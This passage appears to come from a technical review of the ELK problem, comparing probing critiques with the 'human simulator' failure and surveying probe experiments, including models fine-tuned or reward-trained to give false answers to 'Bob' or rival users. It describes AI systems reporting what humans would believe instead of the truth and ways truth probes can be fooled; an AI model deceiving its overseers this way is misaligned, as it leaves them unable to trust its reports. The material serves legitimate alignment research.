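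Christiano gave two reasons for doubt. The labels may contain errors, and a model that already predicts human behaviour can reuse that ability to predict the labels, while honest answers require a new translation from its internal concepts into language. He illustrated the second reason with made-up figures. If describing the model of the world takes a trillion bits, honest translation might add 10,000 and predicting human answers only 1,000. Training that favours shorter descriptions would then produce the instrumental policy. In a further post, he argued that imitating human inference could be simpler than translating even for a model that did not otherwise need to predict people. This is close to the human simulator of the ELK report.

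Evan Hubinger worked on the problem with Christiano and wrote a follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He compares two models, M⁺ and M⁻, which share a world model and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and differ only in the last step. M⁺ translates the question into its internal language, finds the answer among its conclusions, and translates that answer back. M⁻ treats the question as a string of characters and looks up what it has concluded a human would reply. Both fit the training data perfectly, so which one training produces depends entirely on the prior, meaning how probable each model was before training.

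Hubinger thinks a plain preference for simplicity might be enough to make M⁺ competitive, because a model of a world with people in it has to contain a lot of information about language, which M⁺ could reuse. But this plausibly fails in some cases. If the model represents people neuron by neuron, the meanings of words may be hard to extract from it. If it represents how people use language, including their biases, the information that is easiest to copy includes their mistakes, and M⁺ ends up behaving like M⁻. Hubinger tests proposals by having a "defender" suggest a prior and an "attacker" look for a bad model that the prior favours, which is essentially the game of builder and breaker.

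The Game of Life example also has a precursor, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which records a week of work with Christiano on the version of the problem in which imitating human inference is simpler than translating. According to a note at the top, the ELK report has made it obsolete.

In the earlier posts, the instrumental policy was a threat mainly because it could use the predictor's model of people. Christiano and colleagues deliberately changed this so that the human simulator has its own model, which they call a small step forward. The argument therefore also applies to a predictor that has never had to predict a person. Hiding the predictor's knowledge of people from the reporter would not solve the problem, because the reporter could still learn to model them by itself.

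Christiano and colleagues place ELK close to ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's model of the world to a human's so that goals stated in human terms can guide the AI. They give much of the credit to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worked on it for years. They also discuss mechanistic interpretability, which examines a network's internal parts to understand how it computes its outputs. If one neuron tracked whether the diamond was in the room, researchers could look at that neuron. The problem is hard when a human concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, because a reporter can then make up the structure that researchers are looking for. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues consider training a reporter and interpreting a network by hand to be closely related, but they do not cite any of the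 papers on probing.

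## What the human simulator added to the older critique

A small model trained on labels can score well for the wrong reason. In the probing dispute, Hewitt and Liang considered two explanations for an accurate probe: ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech, or the probe learned to tag words by itself. The human simulator doesn't fit either explanation neatly. It gets its information from the predictor and may have to do very little with it, but its answer depends on whether the diamond looks safe, when the owner asked whether it is safe.

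| | Probing dispute | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Bad solution | The probe memorizes the labelling task | The reporter gives the answer a person would give |
| What it takes from the larger model | Mostly the identity of the word | The predicted footage, or a human opinion the predictor has already worked out |
| Labels | Assumed correct | Correct only where people can judge |
| Where its answers are wrong | Often nowhere in the test data | In cases that people misjudge, which the training data leaves out |
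| Simpler solution | Usually the good one | Possibly the bad one |
| Evidence | Measurements against a baseline | Reasoning about imagined cases |

### Reading the wrong variable

Hewitt and Liang came close to this idea when they compared ELMo's layers. A first-layer probe that relies on word identity reads a real variable from the representation, but a different one than its designers had in mind.

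In ordinary text, however, a word's identity often doesn't determine its part of speech. A word like "love" appears with both noun and verb tags, so a probe that used only word identity would get some of them wrong. This kind of error never appears in the SmartVault's training cases, because in all of them the diamond is there exactly when it looks as if it is.

The two critiques also concern different harms. A probe that has memorized tags usually gets them right on new text too, so the harm is that researchers draw a false conclusion about ELMo. The SmartVault's owner wants correct answers and doesn't particularly care where they come from, so it wouldn't matter if a reporter ignored the predictor, provided it could work out for itself where the diamond was.

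A forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, explains why this is unlikely to work. It treats the human simulator as one example of a wider class of reporters that reason for themselves instead of looking up what the predictor has worked out. Such a reporter might use concepts unlike a person's and still answer every training question. It would fail on harder questions because it learned to reason only from questions that people can answer, so it had no way to become more capable. On this account the reporter need not be trying to please people, and the failure is close to the older worry that the probe learned the task.

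I think this description fits a reporter with its own model of human reasoning well, but fits less naturally when the reporter finds and copies a person's opinion that the predictor has already computed. The post mentions the second case only in passing, as a separate obstacle.

### When the labels are in doubt

In part-of-speech tagging, there is little difference between predicting what annotators would say, as a human simulator does, and reporting the correct tag. Hewitt and Liang note that the difference between an adjective before a noun and a compound of two nouns is quite subtle, and the annotators marked "rental" in "rental equipment" as an adjective. If trained annotators do this consistently, their choice more or less settles what the tag is, so a probe that predicted them perfectly would be a perfect tagger. But whether a diamond is in the vault does not depend on what the labeller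 believes.

ELK is a problem because human labellers have limited knowledge and limited time to think, not because they lack data. They even see the second part of the video, which the predictor has to forecast. By the data-processing inequality, the predictor's internal numbers can't contain more information about the diamond than its inputs do, so someone who knew exactly how the world works and could compute without limit could label every case from the actions and footage alone. The probing researchers had run into similar limits when they moved from asking how much information a representation holds to asking how easily a probe can extract it.

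### An example with two variables

A small example shows how a probe can read the wrong variable. Let z be +1 if the diamond is there and −1 if it isn't. Let o be +1 if it looks to a person like the diamond is there and −1 if it doesn't. In every training case, z = o.

Suppose the predictor's representation contains both variables, with o on a larger scale, so that it is the vector (z, 3o). A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ computes the score

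score = w₁z + 3w₂o

A positive score means "safe" and a negative one "stolen". Training pushes the score towards the label, which is z. Because o equals z in training, the probe fits perfectly whenever

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. The pair (1, 0) uses only z, so it is the direct translator of this small world, while (0, 1/3) uses only o. Every solution has the form (0.1 + 3c, 0.3 − c) for some number c, and the sum of its squared weights is 0.1 + 10c². This sum is smallest when c = 0, which gives the pair (0.1, 0.3).

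Training would probably produce something like this solution. Gradient descent on the squared error reaches it if both weights start at zero, and adding a slight penalty on large weights gives almost the same result. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of squared weights as the complexity penalty in their pseudocode, though they doubt that it is the most realistic choice.

If the predictor instead represents the diamond's presence on the larger scale, as (3z, o), the same calculation gives weights of (0.3, 0.1). The table shows what the two probes do.

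| Case | z | o | Score with (z, 3o) | Score with (3z, o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open theft | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hidden theft | −1 | +1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In a hidden theft, the first probe answers "safe" and the second answers "stolen", although they give the same answers on every case like those in training. If the scales are a for z and b for o, the score for a hidden theft is (b² − a²)/(a² + b²), so the variable with the larger scale decides the answer. Repetition has the same effect as scale. If o appeared nine times in the representation at its ordinary size, and z once, the score would again be 0.8.

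This is a case of aliasing, where two candidate labels agree on every training example and the data can't show which one a probe has learned. Accuracy on held-out cases of the same kind is 100 percent for every value of c. Selectivity can't help either, because it subtracts the accuracy that the same type of probe reaches on random labels, and that figure doesn't depend on which solution the real probe found. A probe that reads o has memorized nothing, so a test for memorization wouldn't flag it.

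The information-theoretic measures do no better. If half the training cases are thefts, the representation holds one bit of information about z, the maximum possible. We could correctly conclude that the representation encodes whether the diamond is there, and the probe would still get hidden thefts wrong. Description length can differ between weights, but if Alice and Bob expect small weights, the weights (0, 1/3) of the probe that reads appearances take fewer bits to send than (1, 0).

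One correctly labelled hidden theft would be enough to determine the weights, because it adds the condition −w₁ + 3w₂ = −1, and only (1, 0) satisfies both conditions. But the owner doesn't know which cases are hidden thefts. A later section describes experiments in which the researchers do know.

Experiments suggest that scale matters in larger networks too. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built datasets from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying it by a larger factor. When both features matched the label 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, networks could rely more on it even when it was less predictive, and this bias was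 stronger in deeper networks. In a version with images, each feature determined the colour of a shape, and the network was biased towards the larger shape. The paper also cites an earlier finding that when image features are equally predictive, a network typically comes to represent the one that was most linearly decodable before training.

Linear models showed relatively little of this bias. In those datasets the two features sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could learn from the labels how much weight to give each. This is consistent with the two-variable SmartVault example, where the features never disagree and the labels therefore can't determine how to weight them.

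Researchers at Anthropic found a related effect in probing methods. They modified GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, by adding features such as sycophancy, punctuation and tense that were uncorrelated with whether a solution was correct. The methods did worse when the added feature was one of the most salient. This is weaker evidence about aliasing because the distracting feature didn't match the right answer in the first place.

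The two-variable example also simplifies the problem by giving z and o their own coordinates. In a real predictor, the diamond's presence might be a complicated function of thousands of numbers. If a linear probe can't recover z at all, it can only learn to read o, just as it would if z had a scale of zero.

### Why a smaller probe may not help

Hewitt and Liang reduced memorization by making the probe smaller, which should also work against some human simulators. A reporter that works out what a person would conclude from predicted footage needs a model of human reasoning and enough computation to run it, and a linear probe has neither.

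However, the predictor may already have done that work. In an appendix on weight sharing, Christiano and colleagues note that a realistic predictor needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could plausibly reuse. They think this is almost inevitable if the two are trained together. If a guard appears in the footage, for example, predicting whether he will raise the alarm requires modelling whether he believes the diamond is still there. If a single direction in the representation tracks this belief, a linear probe can read it with few weights. The probe would be small and highly selective, but it would report what the guard believes rather than whether the diamond is there.

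Christiano and colleagues raise the same possibility for individual neurons: researchers looking for a neuron that represents the diamond might instead find one for "human thinks there is a diamond". They suggest that its relationships to other neurons could reveal the difference. This seems reasonable, since the person's belief should depend on what they can see, while the diamond's position shouldn't. However, researchers would need to understand much more of the network than that one neuron.

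Christiano and colleagues doubt that having people inside the predictor makes the problem easier. Researchers could, for instance, favour reporters that help to describe the predictor compactly. But the direct translator and the human simulator both specify how people answer questions, so they describe the human part of the predictor equally well, and any advantage for honesty has to come from the rest of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues expect other attempts to exploit the overlap to amount to "treading water".

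A small reporter is also no safeguard when the honest answer takes more work than the human one. In the Game of Life example, the direct translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only how the objects move, flicker and collide, and Christiano and colleagues expect that description to grow more slowly. For large enough objects, a limit on size would rule out the direct translator first. The probing researchers knew a mild form of this problem, since their simplest probes could miss part of what ELMo encoded, but they had no reason to fear that a small probe would find something else that fitted the labels just as well. (A later section takes up penalties on complexity in detail.)

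### Making up the structure

Christiano and colleagues come closest to the 2019 worry in their passage on interpretability, where they warn that a reporter can "make up" the structure researchers are looking for. They consider the problem worst when it takes more information to describe how a familiar concept depends on the network's internals than to describe the predictor itself.

If a cipher's key can be as long as the message, then for any string of random letters and any text of the same length, there is a key that turns the string into the text. Producing the text and the key shows nothing about the letters, because the content came from the key. Similarly, an interpretation that is longer than the network may include its own model of vaults and diamonds, only loosely connected to the network's numbers.

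This is essentially Hewitt and Liang's concern about powerful probes. A control task measures one form of it by testing how well a probe can impose labels that the larger model had no reason to represent. But their labels were random, so nobody would mistake them for a discovery about English. A made-up interpretation could match what the evaluators expect to find, making it harder to reject. Random labels don't measure that risk; for that, one would want to test how easily the same method finds a plausible but false structure.

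Christiano and colleagues don't propose such a control. They expect evaluators to check whether interpretations of different parts of the network are consistent, and to judge which interpretation is less likely to rely on concepts invented from scratch. They think a complete definition of these checks would be a plausible solution to ELK, either as a training objective or as a recipe for automated interpretability. Without one, we don't know whether checks that work on current models will work on more powerful ones. Their nearest equivalent to a control is a proposal to favour reporters that stop working when attached to a different predictor. This somewhat resembles Hewitt and Liang's comparison between ELMo and an untrained network.

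### What the older work could measure

Selectivity gave researchers a number to argue about. Critics could rerun the experiment with a different measure, or propose and test a different control. Researchers could check each other's claims even when they disagreed about what a measurement meant.

The 2021 argument had no experiments, no baseline and no measure of how close a reporter was to the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues defend working without experiments partly on the grounds that existing models were too weak to show the problem properly. They say the builder-breaker game plays a role similar to proof or experiment in other fields. But the game relies on a researcher's sense of what is plausible, and it shows only whether a strategy can fail. The two-variable example suggests that the degree of failure matters too, since the score for a hidden theft can fall anywhere from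 −1 to 1 depending on the relative scales of z and o.

The older methods suggest a baseline, but it doesn't work on the ELK training cases. Researchers could train one reporter on the predictor's internal computation and another on the predicted footage alone, then measure how much better the first one does. This resembles Pimentel and colleagues' control functions, which discard the context and keep the word. People can judge the training cases from what they see, so the footage-only reporter could also get every answer right, and then even a perfect direct translator would show no gain. A useful measurement has to include cases where the footage is misleading and the experimenters know what really happened.

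### Is this only shortcut learning?

Many machine-learning researchers will find the human simulator familiar. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons using training pictures in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would fit these pictures, and no test with similar pictures can tell the rules apart. The network learned to use location, and when Geirhos and colleagues removed that clue, its performance dropped to random guessing. On this view, a reporter that relies on whether a scene looks safe to a person is also using a shortcut.

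D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the tie in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Across applications in vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to reveal what a model relies on.

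They contrast this with structural failures, where the wrong rule performs better in training. One of their examples is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. In effect, the network had learned to use the doctor's opinion. The ink was valuable evidence in training because the doctors may have known things that the image didn't show, but it wouldn't be there when the network had to help with a new diagnosis.

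The distinction fits ELK well. Systematic mistakes in the labels lead to a structural failure. With perfect labels, the human simulator still fits the data as well as an honest reporter does, which is underspecification. So I think the objection is right about the mechanism. The human simulator is a shortcut, and researchers already understood why ordinary test data wouldn't expose it.

The best reply is that the usual remedies require knowledge the owner doesn't have. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing models on data that differ systematically from the training data. A good test has a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, and is hard for most current models. If a network recognizes cows by the grass around them, researchers can photograph a cow on a beach, and anyone can label the picture. Whether a hidden theft occurred also has a well-defined answer, but the people running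 the test don't know it. Some stress tests need no labels, only knowledge of which changes to an input should not change the answer, but people may not know that either when they can't follow the plan.

Changing the training data is also harder in ELK. Researchers can block many shortcuts by breaking the link between the clue and the label, for instance by collecting pictures of cows away from pastures. In ELK the clue is the human judgment that produced the label, so collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't break the link.

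Disagreement between models might still give a warning without any labels. In the two-variable example, different starting weights lead to different values of c, and the score for a hidden theft under (z, 3o) is 0.8 − 6c, so a probe that ended with c above about 0.13 would correctly answer "stolen". As a practical safeguard, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different data, penalties and architectures, and treating a plan as problematic if any of them reports tampering. But if every probe starts with weights close to zero, they all end near (0.1, 0.3) and answer "safe". Agreement between reporters is therefore weak evidence that the diamond is safe, unless there is reason to think at least one of them uses z.

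ELK also differs from most examples of shortcut learning because the predictor already contains the correct information for a reporter to find. A network that identifies cows by looking for grass may never have learned what a cow is, but the SmartVault predictor had to account for the tampering to forecast the footage. This gives researchers a reason to examine how a reporter reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves.

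The reply applies fully only when people can't discover the truth in time, and often they can. A biopsy may show whether a lesion was cancerous, and the thief's screen may tear a week later and reveal an empty pedestal. Researchers can collect such cases, label them correctly and treat the human's opinion like any other misleading clue. This doesn't help with a plan whose effects nobody ever notices, or one that does irreversible damage before anyone notices.

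## Adding examples on which the truth and the human's answer differ

An honest reporter and a human simulator agree on every case that people can judge, so the obvious remedy is to add examples on which their answers differ. Labeling these examples requires knowing what really happened when the footage would mislead a person. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to get such labels and found a counterexample to each. Later researchers ran experiments on tasks where they already knew the truth.

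### Three ways to get better labels

In the first strategy, a trusted person operates the vault by hand and tries to fool observers. The operator, rather than an observer, then labels the case. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find by looking. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels the case "stolen", so a reporter that simulates the observer gets this training example wrong.

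Inventing a trick can be far easier than spotting one, which gives the operator an advantage. For instance, anyone can encrypt a message, while an equally clever reader might need an exponentially long time to recover it. But the operator still plans in human concepts, and an observer who heard the plan explained would understand it. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the same concepts and reasons with them better than any observer, so it checks all hundred weaknesses, finds the ninth, and outputs "stolen".

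No reporter could check every possibility in a large Bayes net, but this one only has to match the predictor's inferences. It can work out the operator's trick whenever the predictor has, and when the predictor has missed the trick, the direct translator also answers wrongly. The direct translator therefore never fits the operator's labels better than this reporter does. The two reporters give different answers only when the vault's AI uses something that human concepts don't cover, such as a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. A human operator could only carry out such a plan by accident, and would then be as surprised as the observer.

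The second strategy extends what the operator understands. People acquire new concepts by studying, experimenting and testing hypotheses, and AI assistants could do much of this work faster. The assistants might be untrustworthy, but researchers have proposed ways to train safe ones, for example by breaking tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work. An operator with such help could learn the physics of the transistors, use it in a plan and label the result correctly. A reporter limited to today's human concepts would then fail in training.

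The predictor acquired its knowledge through gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to fit data. The difficulty is that acquiring the same knowledge through science may take more computation. Training a stronger version of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training a system that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that adds only slightly to the computation needed to train the vault's AI, so that nobody has a strong incentive to skip it. Within that limit, science may leave some of the predictor's knowledge unexplained. A reporter that makes the best use of the concepts people can reach would then fit all the labels and still miss thefts that can be recognized only with the unexplained knowledge. They present this as plausible, but leave open that someone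 might show science to be as efficient as gradient descent.

The third strategy, called imitative generalization, applies gradient descent to the human model. It trains a model to predict what forecasts people, helped by AI, would make after adopting a given change to the human Bayes net. It then searches for the change that gives the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find improbable. If this works, the operator has a model of the world as good as any that the same computation could have produced for the predictor.

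But the net that predicts best might have no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". Or it might keep those nodes but change what they mean, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted that net could forecast the footage very well and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

The table shows how the candidate reporters answer for three kinds of hidden theft. Each kind of label rules out one more bad reporter, but a more capable bad reporter remains.

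| What hides the theft | Who could label it | Simulated observer | Best use of present human concepts | Best use of AI-assisted science | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trick the observer overlooks | The operator | Safe | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Physics people can learn with AI help | An operator with AI help | Safe | Safe | Stolen | Stolen |
| Physics that only the predictor has learned | Possibly nobody | Safe | Safe | Safe | Stolen |

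### Concepts that do not match

Christiano and colleagues call the problem with the third strategy an ontology mismatch, where an ontology is the set of concepts used to describe the world. In the usual illustration, people think in terms of solid objects and fluids, while an AI represents the world in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this case useful for building simple examples but don't expect it to be typical. It may also be one of the easier cases, because scientists are good at explaining how small things make up large ones.

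A mismatch can also run in the other direction, for example if an AI forecasts events from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the model's internal steps correspond to no concept a person would recognize. They thought language models might already be an example, because researchers could interpret some but not much of the models' internal structure.

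They don't regard the situation as hopeless, because people can study a good model once they have it. Suppose aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, with enough computing power to run it and a way to turn the results into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but finding which parts of it correspond to familiar objects might take only a few years. The right correspondence might even seem obvious once someone had found it.

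However, Christiano and colleagues want to know how people would recognize the right correspondence for any model they might receive. This is the original problem again. People have a model that predicts well and want answers about a diamond, but a search for a reporter may return one that imitates their own best reasoning. The three strategies could still make a vault safer in practice by reducing the number of thefts that fool the labellers. For the worst case, Christiano and colleagues conclude that people must combine better data with regularization that favours the direct translator.

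### Models that answer wrongly for "Bob"

One early experiment on the problem replaced the human's answer with the model's own output. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained language models on each of twelve sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a mistaken rule when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. When asked whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob goes by whether it is the region's largest city.

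The researchers then trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to read either one. In Bob's prompts, a probe that reads the correct answer stays correct, while a probe that reads the model's upcoming output repeats Bob's mistakes.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "true" case than to a randomly chosen "false" one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfectly reversed. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts a probe recovered:

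share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. It ran the model on each question twice, once followed by each possible answer, and fitted a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) to the activations from both runs together.

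A second test resembled the SmartVault more closely. The researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They measured difficulty by features such as the size of the numbers or the obscurity of the city. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Ordinary logistic regression recovered 68 percent.

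The results depended heavily on the layer. Early layers gave little signal. Probes on middle layers usually kept reading the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers were less predictable and sometimes followed the model's output. The later layers still held the correct answer, but probes trained only on Alice's prompts didn't reliably find it. On hard questions, a probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice.

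Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a rule for choosing the layer without using Bob's prompts. The rule subtracts 0.5 from each layer's AUROC on Alice's questions and picks the earliest layer whose result is at least 95 percent of the best layer's. All the recovery figures above use this rule. They also built an anomaly detector that needs no examples of Bob. It learns the usual pattern of probe outputs across layers on Alice's easy questions and flags departures from it. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, but it can't supply the right answer.

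Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment, originally done on transformers, with Mamba, a recurrent language model. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions again found correct answers to Bob's hard ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

These results are encouraging about the baseline in the ELK report, because the probes never trained on a case where the model was wrong. But the setting may have favoured the probes. The models first learned about cities and arithmetic and were then fine-tuned to make Bob's mistakes, in most cases with only small changes to the weights. Such a model might well work out the correct answer and alter it near the end of its computation. Changing all the weights lowered the recovery of ordinary logistic regression only from 68 to 63 percent, so the small size of the changes doesn't fully explain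 the results.

Mallen and colleagues also point out a case they didn't test. A model might always use a process that doesn't track the truth but whose results happen to match it on every question people can check. Nothing like the name "Bob" would then mark where its answers become unreliable, and the alarm would have no switch between modes to detect.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

The "Bob" experiments trained probes on correct labels. At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the labels contain systematic errors, using small models in place of fallible people. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the "student", on those labels and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct ones. They wanted to see whether the student would copy the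 small model's mistakes or use what it already knew to do better. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *weak to strong generalization*, there is reason for optimism because the student's earlier training has already given it the necessary abilities, so it doesn't need to learn the task from scratch.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Students usually recovered about 10 percent when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, the task most like judging an AI's behaviour.

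The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the students often agreed noticeably more than that. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's mistakes, even during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on language tasks, but identifying that moment requires correct labels.

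Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues caution that more capable models could still be better human simulators. Their students had never learned to predict what small models say, whereas language models train on enormous amounts of human writing and may predict human mistakes easily. In a further experiment with linear probes, they created artificial supervisors whose errors were easy or hard for the student to reproduce. Students generalized better when the errors were hard to reproduce, so the main results may be too optimistic about human supervisors.

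"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests an extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were close in size, the term helped little or did some harm. The method relies on the student initially favoring the true answer. If a model initially favored the human's answer, the term would presumably strengthen that answer.

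In a smaller experiment in the appendix, Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy cases with correct labels, which is closer to the ELK baseline. They fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones. The models improved on the full range of puzzles, but on the hard ones they did about as well as models without this training, or slightly worse. Larger models trained on easy language tasks often did well on harder ones. Training on correctly labeled easy cases can therefore be enough for some tasks but not help at all with others, and the researchers could only tell which by checking the models' answers to the hard cases against the correct ones.

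Fine-tuning large models on a weak supervisor's flawed labels also made it easier to extract correct answers from their activations. Linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent accuracy on the original models and 78 percent on the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning the entire model on correct labels gave 82 percent. Training on flawed labels can therefore improve a probe's accuracy even when the model's own output still repeats some of the supervisor's errors, but training the probe requires correct labels.

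### Truth and prescribed answer as one label

In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (September 2026), Dylan Jayabahu of the University of Waterloo used a simple game to isolate the ambiguity of the "Bob" experiments. Each prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, such as L for 0 or K for 1, and what each letter stands for changes from trial to trial.

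Jayabahu distinguishes the true bit from the prescribed answer, which is the answer the rules of the game require. The two are always equal on ally trials, so a probe trained there to predict the truth is the same as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The same thing happens in the two-variable SmartVault example, where appearances take the place of the prescribed answer.

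With a rival, the two labels are opposites, which leads to an exact relation between the probe's scores. Let a be the chance that the probe scores a random rival trial with a true bit of 1 above one with a true bit of 0. This is its AUROC as a truth probe. The prescribed answer is 0 in the first trial and 1 in the second, so its AUROC as a prescribed-answer probe is the chance that the second trial scores higher. If ties count as half, that chance is 1 − a, and therefore

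AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

The relation follows from the labels alone. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who reported only the first figure might conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

To get a model that deceives reliably, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards. The model gained 1 point for giving an ally a true answer and lost 1 for a false one. With a rival, it gained 1.5 points for a false answer and lost 2 for a true one. After training, it gave a false answer in every rival trial tested. Linear probes then read its activations at the last position of the prompt. Some probes were trained only on ally trials, and others on a mixture of ally and rival trials labelled with the true bit.

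At the final layer, the ally-only probes had an average AUROC of 0.006 on new rival trials, across three separately trained models. The mixed probes reached 1.000 in all three. Several other models showed the same contrast:

| Model | Source of the behaviour | False answers to rivals | Ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Reward training | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward training | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
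| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward training | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instructions in the prompt | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | Reward training | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Reward training | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so they were wrong about half the time. Their ally-only probes still tracked the truth. Under aliasing, then, whether a probe follows the prescribed answer depends on the model and the training procedure. Jayabahu tried to predict the outcome from how often a model deceived or how uncertain its answers were, but neither worked across all the models.

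The mixed probe must use some information about the bit beyond the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. A weighted sum of those two can't recover the truth, because the prescribed answer has to count in one direction for allies and in the other for rivals. The mixed probe also can't be the ally-only probe reversed, because reversing that probe would correct its ranking of rival trials but spoil its ranking of ally trials. The depth at which the ally-only probes failed is consistent with the "Bob" results. In the models whose final-layer probes were reversed, and for which Jayabahu plotted every layer, ally-only probes recovered the true bit perfectly at some earlier layer.

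### Refitting a probe or keeping it fixed

A related ambiguity appears when researchers compare a model's behaviour under different prompts, because they can either train a new probe for each prompt or keep one probe fixed. Jayabahu found that this choice can change the conclusion. He gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen system prompts for a simpler version of the game, trained one probe on ally trials from a reference prompt, and applied it to the other fourteen. He also trained a new ally-only probe for each of the fourteen.

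The new probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which alone would suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of the truth. The fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the new probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed this difference.

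Natarajan, Jain and colleagues' *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also shows how much a probe depends on the prompts used to fit it. They fitted probes to Gemma 2 9B by placing the same factual statements after different pairs of instructions, such as one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in the probes' AUROC on fixed test data.

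Keeping a probe fixed does not always work. Jayabahu applied mixed probes trained on prompts that stated the bit to prompts where the model had to work it out. For the reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes trained on the new task reached 1.000.

### What mixed fitting leaves unsettled

Jayabahu draws a limited conclusion from the contrast between 0.006 and 1.000. He trained the mixed probes on about 700 examples and the ally-only probes on about 350, and ran no comparison with equal numbers. More ally examples would have had the same ambiguous labels, so the extra data is unlikely to be the main explanation, but we can't tell from the experiment how much it contributed. He also didn't keep the records needed to show that the mixed probes rank new ally trials correctly.

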